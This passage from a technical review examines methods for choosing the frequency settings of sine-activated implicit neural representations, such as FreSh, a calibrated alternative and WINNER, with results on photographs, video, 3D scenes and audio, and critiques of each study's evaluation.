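Finer gained nothing from FreSh. In a second test, Kania and colleagues removed Finer's bias terms and let FreSh choose the scale, but the average rose only from 34.81 to 34.88 dB, and the Kodak photographs came out 0.27 dB worse. Finer at its default setting also had a higher average than SIREN with FreSh, so switching to Finer helped more than tuning the older SIREN. The tuned SIREN did slightly better only on the Kodak photographs and the paintings.

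Kania and colleagues report that FreSh reduced the remaining error on the Kodak photographs by about 30% across all frequencies. A uniform reduction of that size would raise the PSNR by at least 1.5 dB, but the average Kodak gains in the table are 0.18 dB for SIREN and 1.22 dB for Fourier features. The 30% figure therefore probably doesn't describe a typical photograph at the end of training.

The comparison also lacks a useful control, which would be a higher constant, such as 80, for every image. SIREN's default of 30 was too low for all five images on which Kania and colleagues searched for the best value, so a higher constant might have produced part of the gain without any measurement. They argue against a constant because FreSh chose very different values for different images, even within one collection, but that doesn't show how much the variation improves the results.

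FreSh can lower the embedding frequency as well as raise it. In one test, SIREN was trained on a smooth artificial image made from sine waves with at most five periods, for a tenth of the usual number of steps and at a lower learning rate. FreSh chose an embedding frequency of 10, and over ten seeds this network learned faster than one at the default of 30.

### How close FreSh comes to the best setting

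Kania and colleagues trained SIREN on a Kodak photograph of sailing boats at many embedding frequencies, for 5,000 steps each. The best frequency was 90, FreSh chose 110, and the default is 30. The networks at 90 and 110 reproduced the number on a sail sharply, while the network at the default left it blurred.

They compared FreSh with a grid search on five images, one from each collection. The grid search trains a SIREN at each of 12 values from 30 to 140 and keeps the best.

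| Method | PSNR after 500 steps | PSNR after 5,000 steps | PSNR after 15,000 steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.26 dB | 29.13 dB | 31.18 dB | 2.66 hours |
| Grid search | 27.36 dB | 30.51 dB | 32.02 dB | 32.69 hours |
| FreSh | 27.11 dB | 30.32 dB | 31.81 dB | 2.82 hours |

FreSh took 6% longer than training at the default setting. It had achieved 88% of the grid search's gain after 500 steps and three-quarters by the end of training. Matching may suit short runs better than long ones, which would explain the decline, but five images are too few to establish that. The Kodak example doesn't fit this explanation, because FreSh chose too high a frequency there.

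The time saved depends on how many candidates the grid search would train. For all 50 images and 20 candidate values, Kania and colleagues estimate that a grid search with SIREN would take 584 hours, compared with 30.3 hours for FreSh. FreSh takes the same time regardless of training length, so it adds proportionally more to a short run.

In *FM-SIREN & FM-FINER*, Alsakabi, Mobeirek and colleagues (2025) independently tested FreSh on networks with two layers of 512 units, trained for only 500 passes through the data. The total time rose 43%, from 7.14 minutes for SIREN to 10.22 minutes for FreSh.

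FreSh raised the average PSNR from 25.98 to 26.76 dB on the Kodak photographs and from 29.01 to 29.79 dB on BSDS500, another collection of photographs. It made no difference on a test pattern of concentric circles. Alsakabi and colleagues list scores for six of the Kodak photographs. FreSh was 1.5 dB worse than the default on one of these and between 0 and 0.35 dB better on the other five.

Alsakabi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, FM-SIREN, which gives every unit in a layer its own frequency multiplier. The multipliers are evenly spaced up to a limit set by the image's resolution, so there is no embedding frequency to choose. In their tests, FM-SIREN reached 35.62 dB on Kodak, almost 9 dB more than FreSh. If others reproduce that advantage, SIREN's main weakness is that all its units share one multiplier, and choosing that multiplier well has only a limited benefit.

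### Video

FreSh made the results worse when Kania and colleagues applied it to video in the usual way, with time as a third input next to the two pixel coordinates. They used ResFields, a design whose weights change with time, so they could remove time from the inputs and still represent motion. The table gives the PSNR in decibels at the default setting and then with FreSh.

| Network | Time as an input | Cat video | Bikes video |
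|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | yes | 38.72 → 36.84 | 41.12 → 40.28 |
| SIREN | no | 39.84 → 40.61 | 40.39 → 41.62 |
| Fourier features | yes | 38.14 → 37.38 | 40.92 → 40.29 |
| Fourier features | no | 38.82 → 39.68 | 40.61 → 41.13 |

The frequency that suits a single frame is apparently wrong for changes over time. A pixel often keeps nearly the same colour for many frames, even where neighbouring pixels have very different colours. FreSh measures only individual frames, but it chooses one embedding frequency for all inputs, including time. Raising that frequency to capture fine detail therefore also makes the output fluctuate faster over time. Without the time input, FreSh improved both designs on both videos.

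Alsakabi and colleagues also found mixed results on video. FreSh changed the PSNR by between −0.33 and +1.14 dB on three clips. On a fourth, a distorted recording of a person in a car, the PSNR fell from 33.96 to 24.12 dB, which means the squared error grew nearly tenfold. A user could guard against this by also training the default network briefly and comparing the two.

### Three-dimensional scenes

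A neural radiance field, or NeRF, uses photographs to learn the colour and density at each point of a three-dimensional scene, and can then render it from new viewpoints. The scene is unknown before training, so FreSh has to compare the photographs with pictures rendered from the untrained network. Kania and colleagues simplified the rendering by taking a single sample halfway along each line of sight.

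The gains were smaller and less consistent than for images. On a hot dog scene, for example, FreSh changed the PSNR from 35.97 to 36.26 dB for Fourier features and from 35.81 to 35.70 dB for SIREN, with uncertainties of about 0.14 dB.

FreSh was more useful for Hashgrid, which stores adjustable numbers on a series of increasingly fine grids. Hashgrid's developers recommend a resolution of at least 512 for the finest grid, and Kania and colleagues used 2,048 as their baseline. FreSh chose resolutions between 64 and 256, and the PSNR on the hot-dog scene rose from 34.82 to 35.22 dB. As with the smooth artificial image, the measurement correctly showed that the default frequency was too high.

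In two scenes, one of a Lego model and one of objects made of various materials, the original NeRF encoding did better than the designs tuned with FreSh. That encoding converts each coordinate separately into waves, each with twice the frequency of the one before, so its waves run along the axes of the scene. Kania and colleagues think it did better because the structures in these two scenes also line up with the axes. FreSh can't detect this advantage because its spectrum combines waves of different directions.

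### Networks that FreSh can't tune

Kania and colleagues exclude two designs from FreSh. The original NeRF encoding often contains frequencies higher than any in the target. WIRE, whose activation is a wave that fades out on both sides, raises the frequency again at every layer. Both designs' initial spectra are so far above those of ordinary images that the closest match is no longer informative.

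These exclusions suggest that a network can fit a target well without starting near its spectrum. At its default setting, WIRE averaged 33.54 dB on the five image collections, slightly more than Fourier features did with FreSh and only 0.3 dB less than SIREN at its default. Ranking these designs by how closely their untrained outputs matched the images would have placed WIRE last. The distance is therefore useful at most for comparing settings of one design, and only if some of those settings produce frequencies similar to the target's.

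### Does the initial spectrum "correlate strongly" with performance?

Kania and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2024 preprint that the initial spectrum "correlates strongly" with how well the network eventually fits a given target, but they report no correlation coefficient in the main text or appendices. Their evidence is the selection results above, along with example images and training curves.

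Selection results test only whether the candidate with the smallest distance does well. They don't show whether a network at distance 2 usually does better than one at distance 4, or how much PSNR falls for a given increase in distance. FreSh could choose well even if the other candidates' distances were uninformative, and it could miss the best setting even when distance and PSNR are strongly correlated, as it did by a small margin on the photograph of sailing boats.

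Measuring the correlation requires training a network at every candidate setting for each image and comparing the ranking by distance with the ranking by PSNR. The grid search had already trained SIRENs at 12 settings on each of five images, so computing the matching distances would have taken little extra time and given 60 pairs of distance and PSNR.

Dadela and colleagues report a correlation of −0.82 for SIREN, but it concerns only the image's average frequency, not the untrained network's output, so it doesn't fill this gap. They also tested FreSh on networks of several sizes, and the settings it chose did not follow the best setting as the networks grew.

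## Checking the forecast against trained networks

Checking a method like FreSh, which picks an embedding frequency before training, requires training a network at every candidate setting. One can then compare the method's pick with the default setting, a random pick and the best candidate. Suppose a network reaches these scores on one picture:

| Embedding frequency | 30 (default) | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
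|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | 30.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

A forecast that picks 90 misses the best setting, but the miss costs only 0.1 dB. The exact-hit rate, which is how often a forecast names the best candidate, counts this as a plain failure. A more useful measure is the share of the possible gain:

share = (forecast − default) / (best − default)

Here the share is 1.9/2.0, or 95%. The share is 100% for the best candidate, zero for the default, and negative for anything worse than the default. A random pick from the five candidates would average 31.28 dB, or 64% of the possible gain, so a forecast that obtained 60% would do worse than random picking on this picture.

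The measure comes from research on choosing between algorithms. In *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018) scored entries by how much of the gap to a perfect selector remained. They point out that choosing well matters a great deal when all but one of the options perform poorly, but hardly at all when they perform about equally. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) reports that the best selectors for combinatorial problems closed between 25% and 96% of the gap.

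In that field, the lower baseline is the single option that does best on average over a set of training cases. This is usually harder to beat than a default from an earlier publication, which may suit the new cases badly.

The share is unstable when the default is close to the best, because the denominator is nearly zero. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) therefore reports both an aggregate share, calculated from average scores, and the average of the individual shares. The shares below are aggregates.

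The best candidate's score can also be too high by chance, because it was picked as the highest of many noisy scores. In their five-image grid search, Kania and colleagues avoided this by retraining with the best setting and new random seeds before recording its score.

### FreSh on 90 photographs

Dadela and colleagues published the largest test of FreSh in May 2026. Two of them, Kania and Spurek, had also worked on FreSh. The team took 100 photographs from the LIU4K-v2 collection and reduced them to about 2,000 by 1,400 pixels. They used 10 to calibrate a method of their own and the other 90 for testing.

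The search covered four designs (SIREN, Fourier features, Finer and WIRE) in three sizes: two layers of 128 units, three of 256, and four of 512. It tested 7 to 10 embedding frequencies for each combination, with 15,000 training steps and three random seeds, and took about 5,400 hours of computing. The table gives average PSNR in decibels on the test photographs, omitting WIRE because FreSh can't tune it.

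| Network | Default | FreSh | Best | FreSh's share of the gain | Exact hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN, small | 26.03 | 26.45 | 26.64 | 69% | 1% |
| SIREN, medium | 29.97 | 31.21 | 31.31 | 93% | 17% |
| SIREN, large | 32.06 | 34.07 | 34.60 | 79% | 16% |
| Fourier features, small | 24.72 | 26.35 | 26.54 | 90% | 18% |
| Fourier features, medium | 27.68 | 30.05 | 30.75 | 77% | 1% |
| Fourier features, large | 29.01 | 30.92 | 32.14 | 61% | 1% |
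| Finer, small | 27.26 | 27.15 | 27.32 | below default | 6% |
| Finer, medium | 31.86 | 32.01 | 32.13 | 56% | 20% |
| Finer, large | 34.23 | 34.91 | 36.00 | 38% | 0% |

A random pick would be exactly right 11% of the time for SIREN and Fourier features, which have nine candidates each, and 10% of the time for Finer, which has ten. FreSh averaged 9% over the nine rows. In several rows it was right far less often than chance, which suggests that its errors tend to be in the same direction.

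The forecast's picks were much better than the default in most rows. For medium-sized Fourier features, it almost never identified the best setting but still obtained 77% of the possible gain, evidently because neighbouring settings give similar results.

Only small Finer networks had a lower PSNR with FreSh than with the default. They lost 0.11 dB, and even a perfect choice would have gained only 0.06 dB. Dadela and colleagues also measured structural similarity, a score from −1 to 1 that follows perceived quality more closely than PSNR does. FreSh scored below the default on this measure for small Finer (0.684 against 0.702), medium Finer (0.841 against 0.846) and, marginally, small SIREN (0.678 against 0.680).

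### Why FreSh fails on deeper networks

FreSh assumes that a network learns a target best when the network's initial spectrum resembles the target's. Jayasundara and Patel write that otherwise, training must first overcome the mismatch. The results for different network sizes contradict this assumption.

*Neural Redshift* found that depth raises the frequencies in the untrained output of sine networks. Dadela and colleagues confirmed this by varying the depth and width of untrained networks separately and measuring the spectral centroid, the energy-weighted average frequency of the output. Greater depth raised the centroid in almost every design, while width made little difference except in WIRE and Finer.

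Narrower Finer networks had higher centroids. Finer uses SIREN's initialization, which assumes that the inputs to each sine have a variance of 1. The extra factor in Finer's activation breaks this assumption, and the variance grows as the network gets narrower.

FreSh compensates for a deep network's higher frequencies by choosing a lower embedding frequency. Suppose an untrained two-layer network's output matches a photograph's spectrum at an embedding frequency of 80, and an untrained four-layer network's output matches it at 60. FreSh would then choose 60 for the four-layer network. But if that network does best at 100 after training, FreSh has lowered the frequency when it should have raised it.

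Dadela and colleagues found that, on the test photographs, the best embedding frequency rose with network size in every design except WIRE, while FreSh's choice fell or stayed about the same. FreSh therefore chose values that were too high for small networks and too low for large ones. This fits the results for SIREN, where FreSh's share of the gain was highest at the medium size.

One proposed explanation is that larger networks can use higher input frequencies, and that this outweighs the rise in the initial spectrum. This is plausible but untested. The three network sizes also differ in width as well as depth, so the experiment doesn't establish that depth alone raises the best embedding frequency.

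### Calibrating on trained networks

The alternative that Dadela and colleagues propose, SEC-conf, learns the relation between targets and settings from examples:

1. Choose ten calibration images.
2. Train the chosen design and size at every candidate embedding frequency on each image, and record the best one.
3. Compute each image's spectral centroid.
4. For a new target, find the calibration image with the nearest centroid and use its best embedding frequency.

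This calibrated method achieved 95% to 96% of the possible gain for SIREN, 87% to 90% for Fourier features and 94% to 98% for WIRE. For large Finer networks it reached 35.81 dB, or 89% of the possible gain, compared with 38% for FreSh. It did slightly worse than FreSh on medium Finer networks and worse than the default on small ones, where almost no gain was possible.

Dadela and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Calibrating SIREN at one size takes 90 training runs, even with only one random seed, while FreSh takes none. The calibration images also came from the same collection as the test images. A user who changes the network's design or size needs to calibrate again, but can reuse the published results for the networks in the study.

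The calibrated method also doesn't use an untrained network. It uses the target's centroid and the results of earlier training, so its success doesn't support forecasting from untrained outputs. Its success does show that a few trained examples can provide information that FreSh's comparison of spectra doesn't capture.

The forecast picked the exact best setting 64% of the time for large SIREN networks. This result would be less impressive if most photographs shared the same best setting, because always choosing that setting would do equally well. A useful control would be to copy the best setting of a random calibration image, ignoring the centroid.

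The hit rates are also unstable, so PSNR is the safer basis for judging either method. Computing the centroid from magnitudes instead of energies raised the hit rate for large SIREN from 64% to 84%, but raised PSNR only from 34.49 to 34.54 dB. Dadela and colleagues report the calibrated method's hit rate for small Finer networks as 22% in their main results and 54% in an appendix.

They also applied the existing calibration to the five image collections on which Kania's group tested FreSh. The calibrated SIREN averaged 36.80 dB, against 34.62 dB for FreSh, but better settings probably don't account for most of this advantage. The difference on the Kodak photographs was 5.2 dB, but Kania's group gained only 0.84 dB over the default by searching for the best setting on five images.

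Dadela and colleagues took the FreSh scores from the earlier paper but ran the calibrated networks themselves, so a difference in image resolution or training setup could explain much of the gap. On the two collections of face photographs and the chest X-rays, the calibrated SIREN ranged from 0.25 dB worse to 0.80 dB better than FreSh.

### The same setting for every picture

Another experiment in the same study can be used to check how much of FreSh's gain would come from using the same higher value for every picture. The default value was the lowest of the nine candidates for both SIREN and Fourier features.

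To compare designs that start with similar frequencies, Dadela and colleagues chose the embedding frequency at which an untrained SIREN had about the same centroid as an untrained Finer at its default setting. This was 80 for small SIREN networks and 90 for medium and large ones. The same procedure gave 4 for Fourier features at every size. They used these values for all photographs.

The table gives each method's gain over the default in decibels. The default scored up to 0.2 dB lower in this experiment than in the main one, so gains are easier to compare than scores.

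| Network | FreSh | Same setting for every picture | Calibrated method | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN, small | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| SIREN, medium | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| SIREN, large | 2.01 | 2.24 | 2.43 | 2.54 |
| Fourier features, small | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.82 |
| Fourier features, medium | 2.37 | 2.42 | 2.77 | 3.07 |
| Fourier features, large | 1.91 | 1.85 | 2.73 | 3.13 |

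On these photographs, choosing a separate value for each picture with FreSh brought no clear benefit over a fixed setting, which did at least as well for SIREN and about equally well for Fourier features. The calibrated method did better than the fixed setting mainly on the larger networks. FreSh might have an advantage on more varied targets, since one setting would suit them less well.

The fixed settings came from untrained outputs, so this result also shows that the initial spectrum can be used to transfer a well-chosen default from one design to another without training. At their defaults, large Finer networks were 2.2 dB ahead of large SIRENs. When Dadela and colleagues raised SIREN's initial centroid to match Finer's, the two reached 34.21 and 34.14 dB. When they instead lowered Finer's centroid to match SIREN's, Finer fell to 31.81 dB, close to SIREN's 31.97 dB. Most of the difference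 between the large networks therefore came from their initial frequencies.

This didn't extend to Fourier-feature networks, which use ReLU layers after the embedding. Large ones reached only 30.72 dB after matching, 3.4 dB less than Finer. The initial centroid is more informative for comparing two sine networks than for comparing networks with different activations.

### Difficult targets and informative networks

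A strong correlation between frequency and PSNR may reflect properties of the targets rather than the networks. Dadela and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.70 to −0.87 between a photograph's centroid and its PSNR, across four designs and three sizes. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, and −1 means the two orders are exactly opposite.

In this analysis, every network of a given design and size used the same default setting. The initial spectrum was therefore the same for every photograph, apart from random variation, and can't explain why the networks fit some photographs better than others. The correlation helps predict which photographs will be hard to fit, but it doesn't help choose an embedding frequency.

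Even when one compares different settings, pooling several targets can give a misleading answer, as in this invented example with two pictures and three settings:

| Picture | Distance between initial and target spectrum | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1, 2, 3 | 38, 39, 40 |
| Detailed | 7, 8, 9 | 26, 27, 28 |

For each picture, the closest match gives the worst result, but the ordinary correlation between distance and PSNR over all six pairs is −0.92, which looks like strong support for matching. This pooled correlation is negative only because the detailed picture is harder to fit and also has larger distances. It is therefore better to calculate the correlation separately for each picture and then average the results.

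### Pictures with the same centroid

The calibrated method gives the same setting to any two targets with the same centroid, even if their spectra are very different. Suppose one picture has all its energy at frequency 10, while another has 90% at frequency 2 and 10% at frequency 82. Both have a centroid of 10, since 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 82 = 10. A network that can't learn frequencies above 20 could fit the first picture completely but would miss a tenth of the second picture's energy.

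The median frequency, below which half of the energy lies, would distinguish these two pictures, since their medians are 10 and 2. Dadela and colleagues tried the median instead of the centroid on their photographs and found almost no difference. Large SIRENs reached 34.44 dB with the median and 34.49 dB with the centroid. Photographs tend to have spectra of similar shape, so a single number may be enough to compare them. It is more likely to be inadequate for test patterns and recordings with a few isolated tones.

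### Early leads that disappear

A setting can look best only because training stopped early, so Dadela and colleagues trained their networks to convergence. In small SIRENs, the setting FreSh selected was briefly ahead of the one that eventually did best.

*FiRe* (Shuka, Verma and Singla, 2026) provides a carefully controlled example. FiRe adds a small trainable gate to each sine unit, which adjusts the unit's frequency according to position in the picture. Before training, the gate multiplies every frequency by 1.46, so a direct comparison with SIREN would confuse the effect of the gate with that of a higher embedding frequency.

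Shuka and colleagues cancelled the increase by dividing the starting weights by 1.46. They also widened the ordinary networks to give them at least as many weights as the gated ones. They compared 80 pairs of networks, using 16 photographs and five random seeds, and tested whether the differences within pairs were larger than expected by chance.

After 500 passes through the data, the gated networks were about 1 dB ahead. After 8,000 passes, gated SIREN was 1.24 dB behind and gated Finer was 0.84 dB behind. The gap also depended on how PSNR was scored. At 2,000 passes, gated Finer was 0.50 dB ahead by the highest PSNR reached so far, but only 0.06 dB ahead by its current PSNR.

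The initial spectrum can't distinguish networks with and without the gate, because after the correction the gate leaves the untrained output essentially unchanged. Their tangent kernels do differ, because the gate adds weights that training can adjust. Shuka and colleagues measured the kernel's effective rank, roughly the number of modes with sizeable eigenvalues, and found it 23% to 44% higher with the gate. The higher rank was a reason to expect faster early learning, but it did not predict the later reversal.

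### The FM-SIREN comparison

Alsakabi and colleagues tested FreSh independently but did not train SIREN at every candidate setting. FreSh improved results on photographs by 0.78 dB, but it is unknown whether another setting would have done much better.

The SIRENs in this test also appear to have trained poorly. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, a SIREN with two layers of 256 units reached 26.77 dB on the Kodak photographs. In the revised version, a SIREN with layers twice as wide reached only 25.98 dB, while Finer improved. On the Kodak photograph where FreSh did worse than the default, SIREN scored 19.18 dB with FreSh and 20.66 dB with the default, while every other design scored at least 27 dB.

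The training schedule may have contributed, since Alsakabi and colleagues cut the step size tenfold after every 100 passes. During the last 100 of the 500 passes, the step size was a ten-thousandth of its initial value, so a network that learned slowly was unlikely to catch up. The results are relevant to someone using that schedule, but they are weak evidence about how well FreSh chooses settings for a SIREN that trains properly.

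For three-dimensional scenes, Alsakabi and colleagues used five-layer networks and a different training setup. FreSh changed the PSNR by between −0.27 and +0.32 dB across eight scenes, with an average gain of 0.04 dB. SIREN at its default setting was already within 0.4 dB of the best design on every scene, so any method of choosing the embedding frequency could improve on it only slightly.

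## Recognising and repairing a start from which a signal is not learned

A poor embedding frequency usually lowers the trained network's accuracy by a few decibels, but with some sound recordings the network outputs near silence. Chandravamsi, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, call this failure a spectral bottleneck. It can occur when most of the target lies at frequencies far above those in the untrained network's output. The network then fails to learn even the target's low frequencies, although it could have reproduced them.

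Chandravamsi and colleagues encountered the problem while storing fluid-flow data. SIREN worked well in two and three dimensions but badly on long one-dimensional signals. A photograph 1,000 pixels wide has at most 500 cycles from side to side, while a sound clip of 150,000 samples can have 75,000 over the same input range of −1 to 1.

### Eight signals and one recording

*Improving Accuracy and Efficiency of Implicit Neural Representations* (Chandravamsi, Shenoy and Frankel, 2025) studies the failure using a signal with energy at all frequencies and seven more made from it by removing more and more of the low frequencies. The PSNR of a SIREN with four hidden layers of 222 units declined from the first signal to the fourth, and its output was nearly zero for the remaining four. The network could in principle have reproduced part of the spectrum of these later signals, but it captured almost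 none of it.

The same thing happened with a real recording, tetris.wav. For sound, people commonly multiply SIREN's first-layer embedding frequency by 100, from 30 to 3,000. At that setting the network scored 13.4 dB with an output of practically zero. Raising the frequency further helped, but the best score was only about 23.5 dB, at 30,000. Larger networks and different step-size schedules didn't solve the problem. Four other designs (WIRE, Finer, HOSC and Gauss) all ended at 13.4 dB with a zero output. Converting the input to random Fourier features avoided the failure, as did starting with a wider range of biases.

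A score of 13.4 dB here means no reconstruction at all, rather than a bad one. The error of a silent output equals the target itself, so silence scores higher on quieter recordings. In Chandravamsi and colleagues' comparison of eleven recordings, WIRE and a ReLU network with encoded positions scored within 0.1 dB of each other on eight. Two such different designs are unlikely to score so closely unless both are silent, so the table uses WIRE's score as the score of silence for these eight recordings. The centroids are weighted by magnitude and given as a share of the highest frequency that the samples can represent.

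| Recording | Centroid | WIRE, probably silent (dB) | SIREN (dB) | SIREN's gain over silence (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shattered | 0.39 | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| voltage | 0.45 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 14.0 |
| arch | 0.50 | 17.2 | 29.7 | 12.5 |
| whoosh | 0.53 | 20.2 | 33.8 | 13.6 |
| tetris | 0.57 | 13.6 | 13.4 | −0.2 |
| relay | 0.63 | 20.7 | 28.5 | 7.8 |
| tap | 0.73 | 21.1 | 20.4 | −0.7 |
| radiation | 0.84 | 34.2 | 32.3 | −1.9 |

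SIREN scored 32.3 dB on the radiation recording, which is probably worse than silence would score, although it would be respectable for a photograph. Compared with silence, SIREN did well on the four recordings with the lowest centroids and failed on all of the other four except the relay recording. Because of that exception, you can't predict from the centroid alone whether a network will fail.

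### Why this is more than slow learning

Under ordinary spectral bias, the network would take a long time to learn the high frequencies of tetris.wav, but it should still learn the low ones. With a fixed tangent kernel, the network learns each mode independently of the others. If the target is the sum of a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part, and the output starts at zero, the output is always the sum of what the network would have learned from each part alone. Adding high frequencies to a target can increase the remaining error, but it can't stop the network from learning the low ones unless the two cancel exactly.

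So if a network loses low frequencies that it could otherwise have learned, either the kernel changed during training or the optimiser mixed the modes. Adam can mix them because it scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which depends on all the errors together.

To look for a change in the kernel, Chandravamsi's team trained a five-layer SIREN on two artificial targets, each a sum of three waves, with the same wave heights in both. One target had frequencies at 25%, 50% and 75% of the highest measurable frequency, and the other at 85%, 90% and 95%. During training, the team tracked the kernel's energy at each frequency, S(k), which is proportional to the average learning rate of frequency k used earlier for forecasts. On the lower-frequency target, S(k) grew at the relevant frequencies and the network learned all three waves. On the higher-frequency target,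 S(k) shrank steadily and the output stayed near zero.

One possible mechanism is that the untrained output is unrelated to the target, so it only adds to the error. If no small change in the weights makes the output resemble the target, gradient descent can still reduce the error by shrinking the output, for example through smaller weights in the last layer. But the gradients of the earlier layers are proportional to those weights, so the kernel also shrinks and learning slows everywhere. This explanation fits the measurements, but nobody has tested it.

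The evidence has two weak points. First, the higher target contained no low frequencies, so the experiment that measured the kernel could not show whether the network also fails to learn frequencies within its reach. The evidence for that failure comes from tetris.wav and the later artificial signals. Second, the printed settings are hard to reconcile with the results. With a first-layer embedding frequency of 300, the first-layer waves complete at most 95 cycles between −1 and 1, while even the slowest wave in the lower target has a frequency of 8,192. Both targets appear to have been far outside the untrained network's range, yet it learned one of them. Either the actual settings were different or an initial mismatch isn't enough to cause the failure.

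### Signs before and during training

The simplest check before training is to compare the target's spectral centroid with the frequencies in the untrained network. For tetris.wav, the centroid corresponds to about 43,000 cycles across the clip. SIREN's first-layer waves reach at most 955 cycles at the usual setting for sound and about 9,500 at the best setting found. The comparison has to cover the whole spectrum, because keeping only the first 64 frequencies, as FreSh does for photographs, would discard nearly everything in such a recording.

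During training, the following measurements help to separate a bottleneck from slow learning:

| Measurement | Slow learning | Spectral bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Climbs above the score of silence | Stays at the score of silence |
| Size of the output | Grows to match the slow part of the target | Shrinks towards zero |
| Relative error Δ(k) at low frequencies | Falls towards 0 | Stays near 1 |
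| S(k) | Grows or holds steady at the relevant frequencies | Shrinks |
| Spectra inside the hidden layers | Change during training | Stay much as they were |

The last row comes from Chandravamsi and colleagues' shorter paper, which compares two recordings. While a SIREN learned a low-frequency recording of Bach, the sums entering its activations spread out and their spectra changed from the third layer onwards. With the other recording, tetris.wav, the energy inside the network was still concentrated at low frequencies after 10,000 passes through the data.

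A more direct test would be to filter out the target's high frequencies and train again from the same starting weights. If the network learns the filtered target but misses the same low frequencies in the full one, the high frequencies are interfering with learning the low ones. A flat output alone doesn't prove this. In *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025), a SIREN and a Fourier-feature network both ended at a trivial solution although their hidden units supplied high-frequency waves. Both were trained with Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slope and can settle at points that are not minima.

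If the network learns the low frequencies and misses only the fine detail, the starting weights may not need changing. In *Optimizing Rank for High-Fidelity Implicit Neural Representations*, McGinnis, Hölzl and colleagues (2025) attribute lost detail to a fall in the weights' stable rank during training. Stable rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer acts strongly. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that makes each layer's update about equally strong in all directions. On the Kodak photographs, this raised a plain ReLU network from 22.83 to 30.04 dB and SIREN from 39.33 to 41.43 dB. They didn't test Muon on a target that causes a bottleneck.

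### Adding noise to the early weights

The repair that Chandravamsi's team propose, WINNER, adds random noise to the starting weights of a SIREN's first two layers. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation s₀/ω₀ in the first layer and s₁/ω₀ in the second, where ω₀ is the embedding frequency and

s₀ = s_max · (1 − e^(−aψ/C))

s₁ = b · ψ/C

Here ψ is the target's centroid on the scale from 0 to 1 used above, and C is the number of output channels, such as 1 for a mono recording and 3 for a colour photograph. For sound, s_max is 3,500, a is 7 and b is 3. For images they are 50, 5 and 0.4. (Both papers print the exponent without its minus sign and give a = 5 for sound, but the noise scales listed for each recording fit the values here.)

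For tetris.wav, ψ is 0.573, so s₀ is 3,436 and s₁ is 1.72. The first-layer waves then have a typical frequency of about 1,100 cycles across the clip, not much more than in an ordinary SIREN with the hundredfold scaling. Most of the change happens in the second layer. The sums entering its sines normally have a standard deviation of 1. Each of the d inputs to a sum is a sine with variance 1/2, so the noise adds ds₁²/2 to the variance, and the standard deviation becomes

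√(1 + ds₁²/2)

With d = 222, this is about 18. Multiplying a sine's input by 18 makes the sine oscillate about 18 times as fast, which raises the typical frequency to roughly 20,000 cycles, within about a factor of two of the target's centroid.

This calculation also suggests why raising ω₀ doesn't have the same effect. SIREN's initialisation divides the hidden weights by ω₀, so a higher ω₀ makes the first layer's sines oscillate faster but leaves the sums in the second layer the same size.

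With WINNER, Chandravamsi and colleagues raised SIREN's score on tetris.wav from 13.4 to 62.7 dB without adding weights. The average over all eleven recordings rose from 34.8 to 64.5 dB. Finer++, a version of Finer that starts with a wider range of biases, averaged 56.5 dB. The score on the Bach recording rose only from 59.4 to 60.5 dB, and ordinary Finer scored higher on it, at 64.5 dB.

It is less clear that the noise has to be adjusted to each target. In eight of the eleven recordings, s₀ was between 3,278 and 3,489, so a constant would have been nearly the same. Scores were also good across a wide range of s₀ and s₁ values. A useful control, as with FreSh, would be to use the same pair of values for every recording. Chandravamsi and colleagues doubt that the centroid is enough to find the best noise scales, and they warn that the results depend heavily on the step size and how it decays.

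The repair matters less for ordinary photographs, because there is usually no bottleneck to remove. On greyscale Kodak photographs, it raised SIREN from 34.9 to 37.6 dB, slightly below Finer's 38.1 dB. Among the individual test images, a picture of noise improved by far the most in percentage terms, from 21.3 to 36.1 dB.

### Choosing the frequencies one by one

A more precise repair is to choose the first-layer frequencies individually. Novello, Aldana and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning the Frequencies*, worked out which frequencies the next layer can then produce. If the first layer contains waves with frequencies ω₁, ω₂ and so on, each unit in the second layer is a sum of waves with frequencies

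k₁ω₁ + k₂ω₂ + …

where the k's are whole numbers, positive, negative or zero. First-layer frequencies of 1 and 20, for example, can produce 19 and 21. The second layer's weights set the heights of these waves. A weight W that multiplies a first-layer wave contributes a factor of at most (|W|/2)^|k| / |k|! to the height. For k = 3, a weight of 0.1 limits this factor to about 0.00002, while a weight of 2 allows up to 1/6. Small second-layer weights therefore leave the higher combinations almost silent, which is consistent with the large effect of WINNER's second-layer noise.

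Some choices of first-layer frequencies prevent a network from representing parts of a picture. Novello and colleagues built a first layer in which every wave had an odd number of cycles both across and down the picture, and the reconstruction was poor. Adding or subtracting these cycle counts always gives two odd numbers or two even ones, so a wave with one cycle across and none down can never appear. Including that wave and its vertical counterpart solved the problem. Too many high frequencies also added noise to the reconstruction. Novello and colleagues' method, TUNER, fixes most of the first-layer frequencies at low values, spreads the rest over a higher range and limits the size of the hidden weights.

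Alsakabi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobi-Anger Method for Deterministic Initialization in Implicit Neural Representation*, go further and copy the target's strongest waves into the starting weights. Their method, JA-SIREN, uses no random numbers. For a network with two hidden layers of M units, it works as follows:

1. Flatten the target into a single row of values and compute its sine transform, which writes it as a sum of sine waves.
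2. Keep the M strongest waves. Wave m has frequency kₘ and height αₘ, which can be negative.
3. Give first-layer unit m the frequency kₘ.
4. Connect it only to unit m of the second layer, with a weight cₘ chosen so that 2J₁(cₘ) = |αₘ|.
5. Set the output weight to +1 or −1, matching the sign of αₘ, and all biases to zero.

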